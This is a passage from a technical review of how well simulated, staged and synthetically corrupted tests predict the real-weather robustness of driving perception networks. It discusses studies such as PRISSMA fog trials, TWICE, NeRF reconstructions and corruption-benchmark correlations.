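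The network's errors carried over only partly. Rosenzweig and colleagues counted which classes the network confused, for example when it marked a sidewalk as road. For large classes such as road, building and sky, the confusions were fairly similar in their larger set of pairs, but for other classes they often differed. The program they trained to tell real from synthetic inputs by the network's output was also more accurate, on average, when given only the regions the network had got completely wrong.

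Rosenzweig and colleagues point out that the program's success doesn't by itself invalidate a simulated test. The program may have detected slightly fuzzier borders that would never change the outcome. But its success does show that a network can behave differently on a real scene and its simulated copy even when its scores on them are similar, so it could also respond differently to rain in the two.

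### Comparing scenes that are not copies

A developer who already has real recordings in rain usually has no simulated copies of them. SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset from 2022, allows a looser comparison. It contains more than 70 hours of driving with varied weather, time of day and traffic, and its creators compared it with BDD100K, a large set of real recordings that also covers many weather conditions. According to Fokkinga and colleagues, detectors lost accuracy in similar patterns on both datasets as conditions became less usual. But they performed best under overcast skies in the real data and in clear weather in the simulated data, so the simulation gives the wrong sign for the effect of moving from clear to overcast skies.

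The two datasets show different streets, filmed with different cameras, so the reversal may not come from how the simulator draws clouds. Real overcast scenes might contain fewer distant cars than real clear ones. Similar trends across whole datasets are evidence that the simulator gets the broad effect of bad weather right, but they can't support a tolerance of a few hundredths.

Elmquist and colleagues' method allows a closer match by comparing groups of similar objects. In their 2022 experiments with traffic cones, they cut out a 120-by-120-pixel square around each labeled cone and searched the real and simulated images for squares with a similar layout. They counted two squares as similar if their labeled areas overlapped by at least 80%.

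In their laboratory, the detector trained on real images drew boxes about equally well in similar real and simulated squares. Its results differed about as little between real and simulated subsets as between two real subsets. A detector trained on simulated images behaved very differently on real and simulated subsets. These results support the usual invariance test, in which a network trained on real data is tested on simulated images, but the evidence comes from small cones in one indoor room with constant light.

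Comparing groups of similar objects also reduces the effect of small errors in the simulated copy. Elmquist and colleagues rendered the same simulated scenes twice, with the camera displaced by about a centimeter and a degree between renderings. The detector's scores on matching cones differed noticeably, but the distributions over groups of similar cones differed less. Comparing objects one at a time can therefore make a copy that is a centimeter out of place look worse than it is.

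The method doesn't need simulation, and Elmquist and colleagues mention using it to compare real daytime images with real night ones. A developer with four unmatched sets could use it to find cars of similar size and position in all of them. At Eindhoven, this would have removed part of the difference in traffic, though not differences in the cars' color or lighting. Many objects have no match, however. When Elmquist and colleagues compared images of the laboratory with simulated images of a hallway, fewer than 20% of the green cones had a match.

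### Detectors on neural reconstructions

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly built simulated copies from recordings instead of modeling streets by hand. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of how detectors react to such copies. The researchers used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), networks that learn a scene's appearance from recorded images and can then render it from any viewpoint. They reconstructed 111 scenes from nuScenes and held back some of the real images to compare each with a rendering from the same position.

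They ran three detectors that locate objects in 3D from camera images. They measured agreement much as Manivasagam and colleagues did for lidar, but in both directions. They treated each version's detections in turn as the correct answers for the other, then averaged the two scores.

| Detector | mAP, real | mAP, reconstructed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.322 | 0.135 | 0.463 |
| PETR | 0.386 | 0.202 | 0.554 |
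| BEVFormer | 0.384 | 0.291 | 0.766 |

All three detectors did worse on the reconstructions, by 24% to 58%. PETR and BEVFormer are practically tied on real images, but a developer who tested them only on reconstructions would conclude that BEVFormer is much better. These reconstructions are also the easiest case, because each one shows the scene from a viewpoint between recorded ones.

Lindström and colleagues reduced the gap by changing the detectors instead of the renderings. After extra training with some rendered images, FCOS3D's score rose from 0.135 to 0.235 on reconstructions and fell from 0.322 to 0.312 on real images. PETR gained a similar amount on reconstructions but fell from 0.386 to 0.351 on real images. The test result then applies to the retrained detector, so the developer has to deploy that one. Training a network to tolerate blurred or missing detail may also change how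 it responds to real rain, so someone has to measure its sensitivity again.

Reconstruction makes it easy to vary the camera's position, so position is a natural attribute to test for invariance. Lindström and colleagues moved the simulated car sideways and adjusted the labels to match. A version of BEVFormer they had retrained on imitation NeRF images scored 0.323 without a shift, 0.296 at 1 m and 0.269 at 2 m. But the renderings also get worse farther from the recorded path, and no real images exist from the new positions. The drop in score therefore mixes the detector's sensitivity to position with the decline in image quality.

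An experiment with a network that maps lane markings and road edges partly separates the effect of unfamiliar views from that of rendering flaws. When Lindström and colleagues turned the simulated cameras by 90 degrees, the network's mAP fell to 0.052 on streets outside its training area. After training on rendered views from many angles, it scored 0.173 on the same images. A good part of the original failure therefore came from the network's lack of practice with unusual views. Learning to cope with rendering flaws could also explain some of the improvement, and Lindström and colleagues stress that the two causes remain hard to tell apart.

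A more recent paper, *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026), supplies the missing real images. The researchers reconstructed scenes from a car's front camera only, then rendered the view from its front-left camera. Because the car has a real front-left camera, they could compare standard detectors on rendered and real images from that position. They report that detections on the two agreed more with their method, GenRe+, than with the alternatives. The same design could test a claim about viewpoint by running the detector on real and rendered images from both cameras and checking whether the gap between real and rendered results is the same for each.

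These studies provide little evidence about weather. Lindström and colleagues excluded night scenes and heavy rain because, in 2024, no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare and water spray. *ReconDrive* (2026) includes day, night, sun and rain among its test scenes, and evaluates detection with the car shifted by up to 3 m. But its 14 scenes also have to cover different maneuvers and traffic densities, so only a few can show each kind of weather.

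### Does a realistic look predict the detector's reaction?

Running detectors on labeled pairs takes a lot of resources, so a simple measure of image similarity would be useful if it could replace this step. The two most common candidates, LPIPS and FID, each use a network trained for another task. LPIPS compares the network's internal responses to two matching images, and lower values mean greater similarity. FID compares the statistics of such responses across two sets of images, so it doesn't need matching pairs.

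Lindström and colleagues found that LPIPS and FID tracked BEVFormer's agreement between real and reconstructed videos more closely than two older measures based on pixels and local structure. Schulz, Zwick and colleagues (2025) argue for the same link in *Virtual KITTI NextGen*. They rebuilt the KITTI streets from public map data and calculated the sun's position from the time of each recording. Compared with Virtual KITTI 2, their scenes had LPIPS values up to two times lower, and segmentation networks lost less accuracy on them. But the new scenes differ from the old ones in layout, materials and lighting all at once, and one comparison between two sets of renderings cannot show that LPIPS would predict accuracy on scenes from another simulator.

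A broader study, *Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026), compared 87,880 image pairs from 21 versions of synthetic datasets and found that no measure was consistently the best. Measures of appearance were more informative where the versions differed in texture, rendering or light, and measures that match points between images did better where viewpoint or spatial structure varied. The study concerned how well synthetic images work for training, so the finding applies to testing only by analogy.

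In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that a network can give the same output on a real image and its simulated copy while relying on different parts of them. To find those parts, they search for a small change to the image that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change form a map of the evidence the network used. For example, the maps might highlight the lane markings in the real image but the sky in the copy, even though the network's output is the same for both.

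They applied this to KITTI images and to copies made by ten image generators, using one network that chooses a steering angle and two that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. Similarity between evidence maps was at most weakly, and inconsistently, related to similarity in appearance or output. To check the method, they planted a known difference in the evidence, which was visible in the maps but not in the outputs.

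This suggests one way a gap that is zero in dry weather could open in rain. Suppose a network finds the lane from its painted lines in real images but from the edge of the road in simulated ones. Its outputs agree on a dry street, but when water hides the paint and leaves the edge visible, the network fails on the real images and still works on the simulated ones. Safaei and colleagues did not test weather, and they describe the maps as noisy and dependent on the search settings. They recommend the method as a diagnostic aid rather than proof of safety.

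Image similarity metrics are also of limited practical use for weather. LPIPS needs a real photograph of the same scene in the same rain, and a developer who has one can run the detector on it directly. FID can compare any set of real rainy images with any set of simulated ones, but it is calculated from whole images, so a distant pedestrian will have as little effect on it as on the realism scores for lidar.

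### Day, dusk and night on one route

The *DrivIng* dataset (Rößle, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers much better material than the Eindhoven videos. A car with six cameras and a lidar drove an 18 km route of city streets, suburbs and highway by day, at dusk and at night. The recordings have about 1.2 million labeled objects. People placed the labels in the lidar scans, so the labels should depend less on what an annotator can see in a dark photograph.

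Rößle and colleagues also built the whole route in the driving simulator CARLA, with over 1,200 buildings and 10,000 traffic signs. In replay mode, the simulator clears the scene for every frame and places each road user where it was in the recording, using the available model closest in type and size. The simulated traffic therefore matches the real traffic frame by frame, unlike at Eindhoven.

So far, Rößle and colleagues have tested detectors only on the real recordings. The camera-based detector PETR reached an mAP of 0.359 by day and 0.224 at night, and the lidar-based CenterPoint reached 0.793 and 0.661. These drops don't measure sensitivity, because the team trained a separate detector for each time of day. Lidar emits its own light, so darkness should hardly affect it, yet CenterPoint's score fell by 0.132, almost as much as PETR's 0.135. Rößle and colleagues attribute the lidar's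 drop to fewer nearby objects at night. Differences in traffic can evidently have a large effect on a comparison between real day and night recordings.

The simulated copy can help remove that effect. A developer would run one fixed detector on the real day and night recordings and on their simulated replays, then subtract the simulated score from the real one to get the gap in each condition with the traffic matched. The developer would then replay the night traffic in simulated daylight. The difference between the detector's scores on the two replays of the night traffic shows how much darkness alone affects it in simulation. Adding the change in the gap from day to night gives an estimate of the effect of darkness on real data. This assumes that the gap depends on the light and not on the traffic, which the developer can check by comparing busy and quiet stretches of the same recording.

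The recordings contain one drive for each time of day and do not vary the weather, so such an experiment could settle a claim about darkness on this route but not one about rain. Because the choice of vehicle models is limited, a replayed car has roughly the right size and position but may not have the right shape, paint or headlights. At night, a detector may depend heavily on the headlights.

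## Do simulated results hold when the test is repeated physically?

Road recordings from dry and rainy days differ in traffic as well as weather, but a staged test keeps the cars in the same positions. The developer places a dummy pedestrian and a parked car at measured positions on a test track, in a hall with fog and rain machines, or in an ordinary room, and records them in both conditions. The developer then repeats the test in a simulated copy of the scene and compares the perception network's results with those from the real recordings.

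### What a staged scene controls

A developer can hold much of a physical test constant in a test hall. *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset* (Fadl, Schön and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings made in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany, of a dummy pedestrian and a car at ten marked distances from 5 to 50 m. The researchers recorded each position in dry air, at five rain rates from 20 to 100 mm per hour, and in fog that slowly cleared from a visibility of 8 m to 100 m. When they moved the sensor vehicle between recording days, they could return it to within about 8 cm of its old position.

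Fadl and colleagues then ran two standard detectors on sample images. At 50 m, DETR's confidence in the dummy fell from 0.97 in dry air to 0.83 in rain of 80 mm per hour. YOLO11x's confidence was 0.72 in dry air, and it did not detect the dummy at all in that rain. The rain also left reflections on the floor, which a physical test includes without anyone having to model them. They did not build a simulated copy of the test, but their data show that in one, YOLO11x would have to miss the dummy in the same rain in which DETR still detects it.

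The weather in such a hall is still artificial. Fog moves when it touches the cold floor and walls, which makes the measured visibility fluctuate, so Fadl and colleagues recommend using images from at least 30 consecutive seconds. They also mention that the hall has no wind or dust. Sprinklers on an outdoor track wet the road but do not reproduce the dark sky that usually comes with rain.

Drop size is a less visible problem. If a sprinkler delivers the right rain rate but its drops are twice as wide as natural ones, each drop contains eight times as much water, so only an eighth as many fall. Each blocks four times as much light, so if the drops fall at least as fast as natural ones, they block at most half as much light in total. The developer records a pass at 50 mm per hour, although the test was equivalent to much milder natural rain. For this reason, Novicki Neto, Reway and colleagues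 (2023), in *TWICE Dataset*, measured the drop sizes of the sprinklers on Ingolstadt's outdoor track in several configurations and compared them with those of real rain.

A staged test leaves two gaps, one between the simulation and the staged scene and one between the staged scene and the road. The sensitivity on the road equals the simulated sensitivity plus the amount each gap changes from dry to wet. If a simulator and a sprinkler both produce drops that are too large, the simulated and staged results may agree perfectly and still fail to reveal a sensitivity to natural rain.

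The British project Sim4CAMSens avoids the second gap by testing sensors outdoors in winter. According to TechWorks' *Weather measurements for the winter test campaign* (2026), one instrument measures the size and speed of the drops and another measures visibility up to 2,000 m. Over two days they recorded a long period of light rain, followed by short periods of drizzle, rain, hail and snow. Natural rain necessarily has the right drops, but the developer cannot repeat the same shower. The readings are also fully accurate only at the instruments, and the rain between the camera and a pedestrian 50 m away may differ. In January 2026, TechWorks said the next steps were to link the measured weather to sensor performance and then build sensor models from it.

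### Free space by day, at night and in fog

Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, staged one scene on a proving ground and rebuilt it in two simulators, each time by day, at night, in fog and in rain. They ran a series-production detector on all the videos and compared its scores. Using two simulators was sensible, because with only one they could not tell whether an error came from that program or from simulation in general.

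The same year, Reway, Drechsler and colleagues tested a network that marks the area where a car can safely drive (*Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving*). In the Ingolstadt hall, they placed a dummy cyclist in front of the test car and a dummy car in the oncoming lane. They lit the hall with 470 lux for day and 13 lux for night, and filled it with fog that reduced visibility to 20 m. They rebuilt the scene in the simulator CarMaker with a camera at the same position and angle. They labeled the real and simulated videos by the same method, which avoids the labeling differences that distorted the comparison on the KITTI street.

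The table gives the percentage difference between the simulated and real values of two rates: the share of free pixels that the network marked as free, and the share of occupied pixels that it marked as occupied.

| Condition | Difference in free area found | Difference in occupied area found |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Night | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Fog | 335% | 0.6% |

In fog, the network marked very little as free in either version, so it classified nearly all the occupied pixels correctly. The difference in that rate between versions was the smallest in the table. A developer who checked only the occupied pixels would have concluded that fog was simulated most accurately.

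The 335% error fits Reway and colleagues' explanation only if they divided by the simulated rate. They attribute the error to frames in which the network found no free space in the simulation, which would make the simulated rate too low. But a rate can fall by at most 100%, so an error of 335% relative to the real rate would mean that the simulated rate was more than four times the real one. If they did divide by the simulated rate, the network found about 23% as much free space in the simulation as in the hall. They also note that the simulator's fog model lacks the physical parameters that define fog, so the simulated fog was not matched to the real fog.

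The simulation gets the size of the effect wrong, but the network is sensitive to fog both there and in the hall, and a developer would fail it on either test.

Reway and colleagues conclude that simulated results for day and night can be sufficient for testing. This may be true of the scores in each condition, but the sensitivity to darkness is less certain because the table doesn't show the direction of the differences. If the real rate was 0.90 both by day and at night, the simulated rates were off by 0.053 and 0.077. The simulated sensitivity is then wrong by 0.024 if both rates were too low, but by 0.13 if one was too high and the other too low.

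The rates also do not show that the network missed the cyclist in the simulation, both by day and at night. In the hall by day, it distinguished the cyclist from the bicycle. One person covers few pixels, so the difference in free area stayed below 9%.

### Injected images and filmed screens

A developer can feed a simulated image to the perception system in two ways. One is to send it to the car's computer over a cable, which bypasses the real camera. The other is to show it on a high-resolution screen and film the screen with the real camera, so that the image passes through the lens and sensor.

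The TWICE dataset contains physical and simulated versions of the same tests. Novicki Neto and colleagues recorded 135 runs on an outdoor track by day, at night, in artificial rain and in snow, with a car, a cyclist, a truck or a pedestrian as the object to detect. They then reproduced the runs in the laboratory, for a total of 154. The laboratory runs used the car's real radar, with equipment that altered its waves to imitate an echo from a simulated object. The lidar recorded only the track runs.

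Staging a physical test can add objects that aren't part of the scenario. On the track, another car had to pull the cyclist dummy, so Novicki Neto and colleagues ran the laboratory version once with the towing car and once without it. If they had only run it without the towing car, any effect of that car on the detector would have looked like a flaw in the simulation.

The labels may also be less accurate in rain or darkness. Novicki Neto and colleagues calculated each object's place in the image from its measured position, then checked the result with a detector, YOLOv4, and adjusted it where necessary. YOLOv4 is less accurate in those conditions, which may affect the corrections.

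Reway later used more than two hours of real and simulated test drives of this kind to introduce a metric called G. It combines established perception scores into one number that compares a real test with its simulated counterpart. A positive G means that the perception system did worse in simulation than on the track.

G was positive in most scenarios. Filming a screen or stimulating the radar over the air consistently gave a smaller gap than injecting the data. Reway concludes that daytime tests may move to simulation, while tests in bad weather need either better weather models or real drives.

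### Does pessimism make a pass safe?

A simulation that underestimates a detector's performance can still wrongly suggest that the performance is invariant. At the Eindhoven intersection, the simulation underestimated both detectors in all four conditions, yet it did not show the loss that rain caused at night, because it underestimated performance much more on the dry night than on the rainy one.

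A simulated pass is conservative only if the simulation is at least as pessimistic in rain as in dry weather, because the real loss then cannot exceed the simulated one. Reway's advice to keep testing bad weather on the track suggests that the gap is larger there. If it is also larger in the pessimistic direction, simulated passes are cautious and the main drawback is false alarms. But G was positive in most scenarios, not all, and an exception in rain would be enough to hide a sensitivity. A developer should therefore compare the gap in each condition, for the separate scores as well as for G, since a combined score can hide a simulation that overstates false detections but understates missed people.

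If the simulated score in rain is known to be too low, it can still be used to calculate an upper limit on the real loss, which is the *real* dry score minus the *simulated* rainy score. For the larger detector on Eindhoven's night scenes, the limit is 0.76 − 0.59 = 0.17, and the real loss was 0.15. In the daytime, the limit is 0.79 − 0.72 = 0.07 but the real loss was zero, so the detector would wrongly fail a test with a tolerance of 0.05. Tests in real rain are also needed to show that the simulated rainy score is too low.

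### Pedestrians in the French fog trials

The French project PRISSMA compared three ways of testing a pedestrian detector in fog. *Carrying Out the First Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment* (Régnier, Boudali and colleagues) describes how 100 differently dressed pedestrians walked the same route through a staged street scene in a fog chamber. Some carried umbrellas, cardboard boxes or a snowboard to disguise their outlines. Each person walked the route twice in each of six conditions, which combined day or night with clear air, medium fog (visibility 23 m) or dense fog (10 m). This produced 1,200 videos of about a minute each.

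For the simulated test, Régnier and colleagues imported a 3D model of the chamber into a commercial simulator and sent 36 virtual people along nearly the same route. The simulator's built-in fog hardly thickened with distance, so they added motionless smoke and adjusted it until it looked right. For the hybrid test, they projected the simulated images onto a screen in a darkroom and filmed them with a real camera.

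They ran the YOLOv3 detector on the daytime images and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which is essentially AP. The table gives the scores at two levels of required overlap between the detected and true boxes, with the sensitivities added.

| Test | Overlap | Clear | Medium fog | Dense fog | Change, medium | Change, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 50% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.64 |
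| Simulated | 50% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.35 | −0.06 | −0.57 |
| Hybrid | 50% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.42 |
| Physical | 70% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.66 |
| Simulated | 70% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.57 |
| Hybrid | 70% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.22 | +0.07 | −0.46 |

In the purely simulated test, sensitivity to medium fog was within 0.03 of the physical result at both overlap levels, and the detector failed in dense fog in all three tests. This agreement is much closer than in the Eindhoven result for rain at night. It is not just a product of fitting, because Régnier and colleagues tuned the smoke to look right rather than to produce matching scores.

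An error of 0.03 can still change whether the detector passes when its result is near the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 and an overlap of 50%, the detector passes in real medium fog but fails in simulated fog. With a tolerance of 0.08 and an overlap of 70%, it fails in real fog but passes in simulation. Simulating the same fog can therefore cause a false alarm or miss a real sensitivity, depending on the tolerance and overlap the developer chooses.

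The agreement may also be partly luck. As visibility falls from 23 to 10 m, the physical score at 50% overlap drops from 0.89 to 0.29, an average of almost 0.05 per meter. Fog tuned by eye could easily be off by a meter or two. The simulated and physical tests also used different people, and Régnier and colleagues were still analyzing the physical data when they published these scores.

Measurement could replace some of the tuning. The staged scene contained calibrated black, gray and white panels. Fog multiplies the contrast between a black and a white panel at the same distance by $t$ from the fog formula. For panels 10 m away, $t$ is about 0.27 in medium fog and 0.05 in dense fog. A developer could adjust the simulated fog until the simulated panels lose the same share of contrast as the real ones, without running the detector.

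Two of the PRISSMA findings conflict with Reway's. In dense fog, the simulated scores were 0.06 and 0.07 higher than the physical ones. In all six comparisons, the hybrid scores, obtained by filming a screen, were further from the physical scores than the purely simulated scores were. In clear air, at 50% overlap, switching from the physical to the hybrid test lowered the score by 0.09, more than twice the effect of real medium fog. Régnier and colleagues conclude that the source of the images affects the detector less than fog does, but this is true only for dense fog.

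The hybrid labels may explain some of the difference. Régnier and colleagues obtained them by scaling the simulated boxes to the size of the filmed picture, which does not correct for lens distortion. Novicki Neto and colleagues found significant distortion in their own filmed images. Misplaced labels could lower the score in clear air, but they don't obviously explain why the score rises in medium fog at 70% overlap. Filming a screen also adds the screen's faults along with the camera's real properties. For example, a screen cannot get as bright as an oncoming headlight, so it is a doubtful way to test glare at night.

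### Finding the source of a disagreement

When a staged and a simulated test disagree, the scores alone don't show whether the simulated fog, camera or pedestrian was wrong. *VIVID* (Aust, Amano and colleagues, 2023), a white paper from a German-Japanese research project, recommends checking a simulation's parts (the surroundings, the path of the light or radar waves, and the sensor) before the whole. A developer might first compare how strongly a simple flat target reflects a lidar beam in the laboratory and in simulation, and only then add weather and traffic. This takes longer, but it guards against errors that cancel out in the final score, as those for darkness and rain nearly did at Eindhoven.

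Another option is to use real sensor data and simulate only the dangerous objects. In a separate PRISSMA experiment, a real car drove on an empty test site while a program merged the lidar points of virtual buses and fire trucks into the car's scans. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared such mixed tests with other methods on a small-scale vehicle and found that they gave the most faithful perception. In a weather test, however, the weather's effect on the inserted objects must also be simulated, because otherwise a virtual pedestrian will appear clear in real fog.

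### Household objects in a room

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) needed only a furnished studio and a phone camera to test whether weaknesses found in simulation were real. The test used a standard image classifier, a network that names the main object in a picture.

They scanned or obtained 3D models of household objects such as a mug, a sandal and a hammer, and also modeled the studio. They rendered each object in many positions and orientations, then chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. A phone app laid each rendering over the camera view so they could match the real object to it before taking the photograph.

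In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. Since it had misclassified half of the chosen renderings, a simulation unrelated to reality would have agreed about 50% of the time. Results were more reliable for simple materials than for metal, and the hammer and the drill were among the objects with less reliable results. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that modeling surfaces more accurately might help, although they had already adjusted the models' shininess and roughness by hand.

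An invariance test is harder to simulate correctly than a single picture because it compares two pictures. Suppose the classifier recognizes a simulated mug both upright and on its side, and each result has an 85% chance of holding for the real mug. If the errors are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Errors that affect the mug in every position, such as a badly modeled glaze, would make the two results more likely to hold or fail together.

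Leclerc and colleagues tested only position and orientation with real objects. In simulation, they also replaced the surfaces of objects with animal skins, such as zebra or crocodile, and the classifier failed on 90–95% of the images it had got right before. Texture is one of the easier attributes to test physically, because a developer can paint or wrap an object and photograph it again from the same spot.

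## Does robustness to synthetic weather predict robustness to real weather?

*3DB* tested a single classifier against real objects, and the staged fog tests covered one or two detectors each, so a developer with a different network can't be sure that the same simulation would predict its performance correctly. Some researchers have compared many networks at once. They score each network on synthetic and on real bad weather, then calculate how closely the two scores correlate across the networks, whereas Rosenzweig and colleagues calculated correlations across scenes for one network. This method requires only published networks and labeled photographs, not a simulated copy of a street. The synthetic weather usually comes from filters applied to clear images.

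### Segmentation networks in snow, fog and darkness

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, did this for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. All the networks were trained on Cityscapes, and their designs ranged from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023).

For the synthetic scores, they applied 15 standard corruptions to Cityscapes photographs, including noise, blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness and image compression. Each corruption comes in five strengths, and they used the middle one because earlier work had found the weakest too mild and the strongest too severe. The real scores came from ACDC, which contains labeled street photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They measured mIoU on both. The table gives their correlations and two columns calculated from those correlations.

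| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Variance explained | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | 59% |

The variance explained is the square of the correlation, the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit on the synthetic scores accounts for. The last column estimates how often the better of two networks on the synthetic test is also better on the real test, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would give 50%.

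Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a "reliable proxy" for real conditions, so researchers need not photograph bad weather. They report that each network's worst score over the 15 corruptions tracked scores in real conditions slightly better than its mean score did, and that two other accuracy measures gave similar results. But they say the corruptions are not reliable for every type of weather, and in one caption they limit the conclusion to "relative analysis", meaning comparisons between networks.

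For snow, that limited conclusion is reasonable. Someone using the synthetic test to choose between two networks for snowy roads would pick the better one about five times in six. For fog, they would be right about three times in five, which is too close to chance to be much use. The result for night is less surprising than it looks, because the standard brightness corruption makes a photograph lighter. None of the 15 corruptions is rain, so the study can't show whether robustness to synthetic rain predicts robustness to real rain.

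The correlations are also uncertain. The paper lists 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor trained on Cityscapes. If these networks were independent, the 95% interval would be about −0.04 to 0.65 for the fog correlation and 0.40 to 0.85 for frost against real fog. But six of the networks are different sizes of one design and five are different sizes of another, so they aren't independent, and the true intervals are probably wider.

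### A perfect correlation without invariance

The correlation between synthetic and real scores stays the same if every real score falls by the same amount. If each of the 26 networks lost nothing in synthetic snow and 0.20 in real snow, the correlation would be 1, but every network would pass the synthetic test despite being sensitive to real snow.

A network's accuracy on new data can be predictable even when the network is not invariant, as a study of real photographs shows. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and on other test sets. One of these was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had gathered later by repeating the original procedure. For the 78 networks with ordinary training, accuracy on the original test set explained practically all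 the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, yet all 78 did worse on the new photographs.

A developer who has real snow scores for other networks can fit a line relating them to the synthetic scores and use it to predict a new network's real score as well as its rank. At a correlation of 0.867, the typical error of that prediction is half the standard deviation of real scores across networks. If that standard deviation is 0.08, the error is about 0.04, nearly as large as a 0.05 tolerance. For fog, where the correlation is 0.349, the synthetic score reduces the error by only 6% compared with assuming that the new network is average.

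A study of invariance would instead compare each network's sensitivity to weather on synthetic images with its sensitivity on real ones. The real clear-weather images would have to show the same places as the bad-weather images, taken with the same camera. Cityscapes can't provide the clear images for ACDC because it used a different camera, and the effect of that difference would be counted as an effect of snow.

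### Why would frost predict fog better than fog does?

The frost corruption lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the photograph. It predicted the networks' scores in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, even though it doesn't look like fog. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the two may look moderately similar to a network.

A simpler explanation is that some networks are better at everything. If scores in clear weather correlate at 0.85 with scores on synthetic frost and at 0.80 with scores in real fog, then the frost and fog scores will correlate at 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, the published figure, even if they have nothing else in common. The 0.85 and 0.80 are hypothetical, but they show how a correlation of this size can arise when the synthetic test contains no information specific to fog.

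*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same universities, gives this explanation some support. It covers 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors. Detectors that scored better on clean images also scored clearly better under the worst corruption. The paper reports a strong link for the segmentation networks too, although one design, DeepLabV3, performed poorly under corruption. The benchmark tested detectors only on synthetic corruptions, so it provides no comparison with real weather for them.

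But general quality can't explain the whole table. If it were the only factor, synthetic fog should have tracked real fog about as well as frost did. Performance on the fog corruption probably depends on some ability that real fog hardly requires. Unlike real fog, the corruption has the same effect at every distance. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test a newer set of corruptions that accounts for distance. The intervals are wide, so chance may also explain part of the difference.

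To separate robustness from quality, Taori and colleagues defined *effective robustness*:

$$\rho = \text{accuracy on the new data} - \beta(\text{accuracy on the standard data}).$$

The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy that an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy would have on the new data. If ordinary networks with a standard accuracy of 0.80 usually reach 0.70 on the new photographs, and another network with the same standard accuracy reaches 0.73, its effective robustness is the difference, 0.03.

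After this correction, synthetic and natural robustness were only weakly correlated. Across the networks with special training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which explains about 6% of the variance. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as blur, correlated more strongly than the average over all corruptions. But training a network on blurred images did not make it substantially more robust on the new datasets.

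The 0.24 comes from ImageNetV2, which contains new photographs of the same kinds of object, not selected for fog or snow. There was little reason for a fog filter to predict results on those photographs, so the 0.24 is not an estimate for weather. The method still applies to the segmentation study. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores without correcting for clear-weather quality, and that correction could lower the 0.759 by a little or a lot.

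A synthetic snow test can help a buyer choose the best network for snow even if it mostly measures general quality. The correlation of 0.867 for snow is also high enough that much of it could remain after controlling for clear-weather scores. If the synthetic and real snow scores had correlations of 0.85 and 0.80 with those scores, which are invented figures, a correlation of about 0.59 would remain. The shared factor behind the snow correlation may also be robustness itself. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that segmentation networks built on transformers, a newer type of feature extractor, were only slightly better than older types on clean images but much better on corrupted ones. If the same networks also perform well in real snow, the synthetic test measures something that the clean score doesn't.

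If general quality fully explained the correlation between networks' scores in synthetic and real weather, clear-weather scores would rank the networks just as well, and a buyer would already have those. The synthetic test is worth running only if it improves on that ranking, and the published correlations don't show whether it does.

### Which corruptions go into the average

A benchmark's predictive power also depends on its mix of corruptions. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six groups by checking whether training on one corruption helped against another. The groups roughly correspond to blur, lighting, color, fine-grained artifacts, spatial changes and a mixed remainder. Across 21 classifiers, the accuracy losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if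 the corruptions were in the same group, compared with 0.10 if they were in different groups.

A network's tolerance of blur is therefore almost useless for predicting its tolerance of changed lighting. For the same reason, testing a network with rain streaks alone does little to show how it will handle the darkness and reflections that come with real rain.

Laugros and colleagues also built thousands of small benchmarks from the 40 corruptions and compared them with natural changes. More varied benchmarks correlated modestly better with the real losses on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and surroundings. The average correlation was 0.695 for six corruptions from two groups, 0.757 for six corruptions from six groups, and 0.796 for 18 corruptions from all six groups.

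These values are much higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.24, partly because the studies measure different things. Laugros and colleagues use the plain loss in accuracy, which is close to a sensitivity, and don't subtract the loss expected from a network of the same quality. They report checking that the classifiers' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but the classifiers include both a small ResNet-18 and a very large ResNeXt, so general quality may still contribute.

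### Networks that happen to suit the simulator

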